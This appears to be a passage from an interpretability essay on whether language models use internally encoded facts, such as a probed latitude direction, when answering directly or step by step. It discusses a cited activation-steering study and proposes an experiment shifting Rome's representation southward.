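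A correct written latitude doesn't show that the model read it from the direction a probe finds. Rome's coordinates appear in many texts, and a model may reproduce "41.9° N" as a familiar string. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, some models could give a person's full birth date but not the year alone, apparently because they needed to write the month and day before they could produce the year. In such a model, the year may not be available in usable form when the model has read only the name. When the question supplies the coordinates, a right answer is even weaker evidence that the model used the coordinates it encodes, since a model with no internal map could calculate the answer from the question.

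A model may be able to reach the better answer without writing out the steps. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning, inserted each into a run with a direct prompt, and noted which ones led to the right answer. From these they computed a direction for each question. Rotating the direct prompt's last activation once towards this direction raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy over 25 tasks from 46 to 85 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for step-by-step reasoning. But they needed the right answer to build each direction, so the direction may carry the answer itself instead of restoring a calculation the model had left out.

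To connect written answers with the probing results, a researcher could shift Rome's activation south along the latitude direction, then ask the model whether Rome is north of Philadelphia, both directly and after it writes out the two latitudes. If the model wrote a more southern latitude for Rome and changed its stepwise answer to match, while its direct answer stayed the same, it would be using its encoded latitude to state a position but not to compare the two cities directly.
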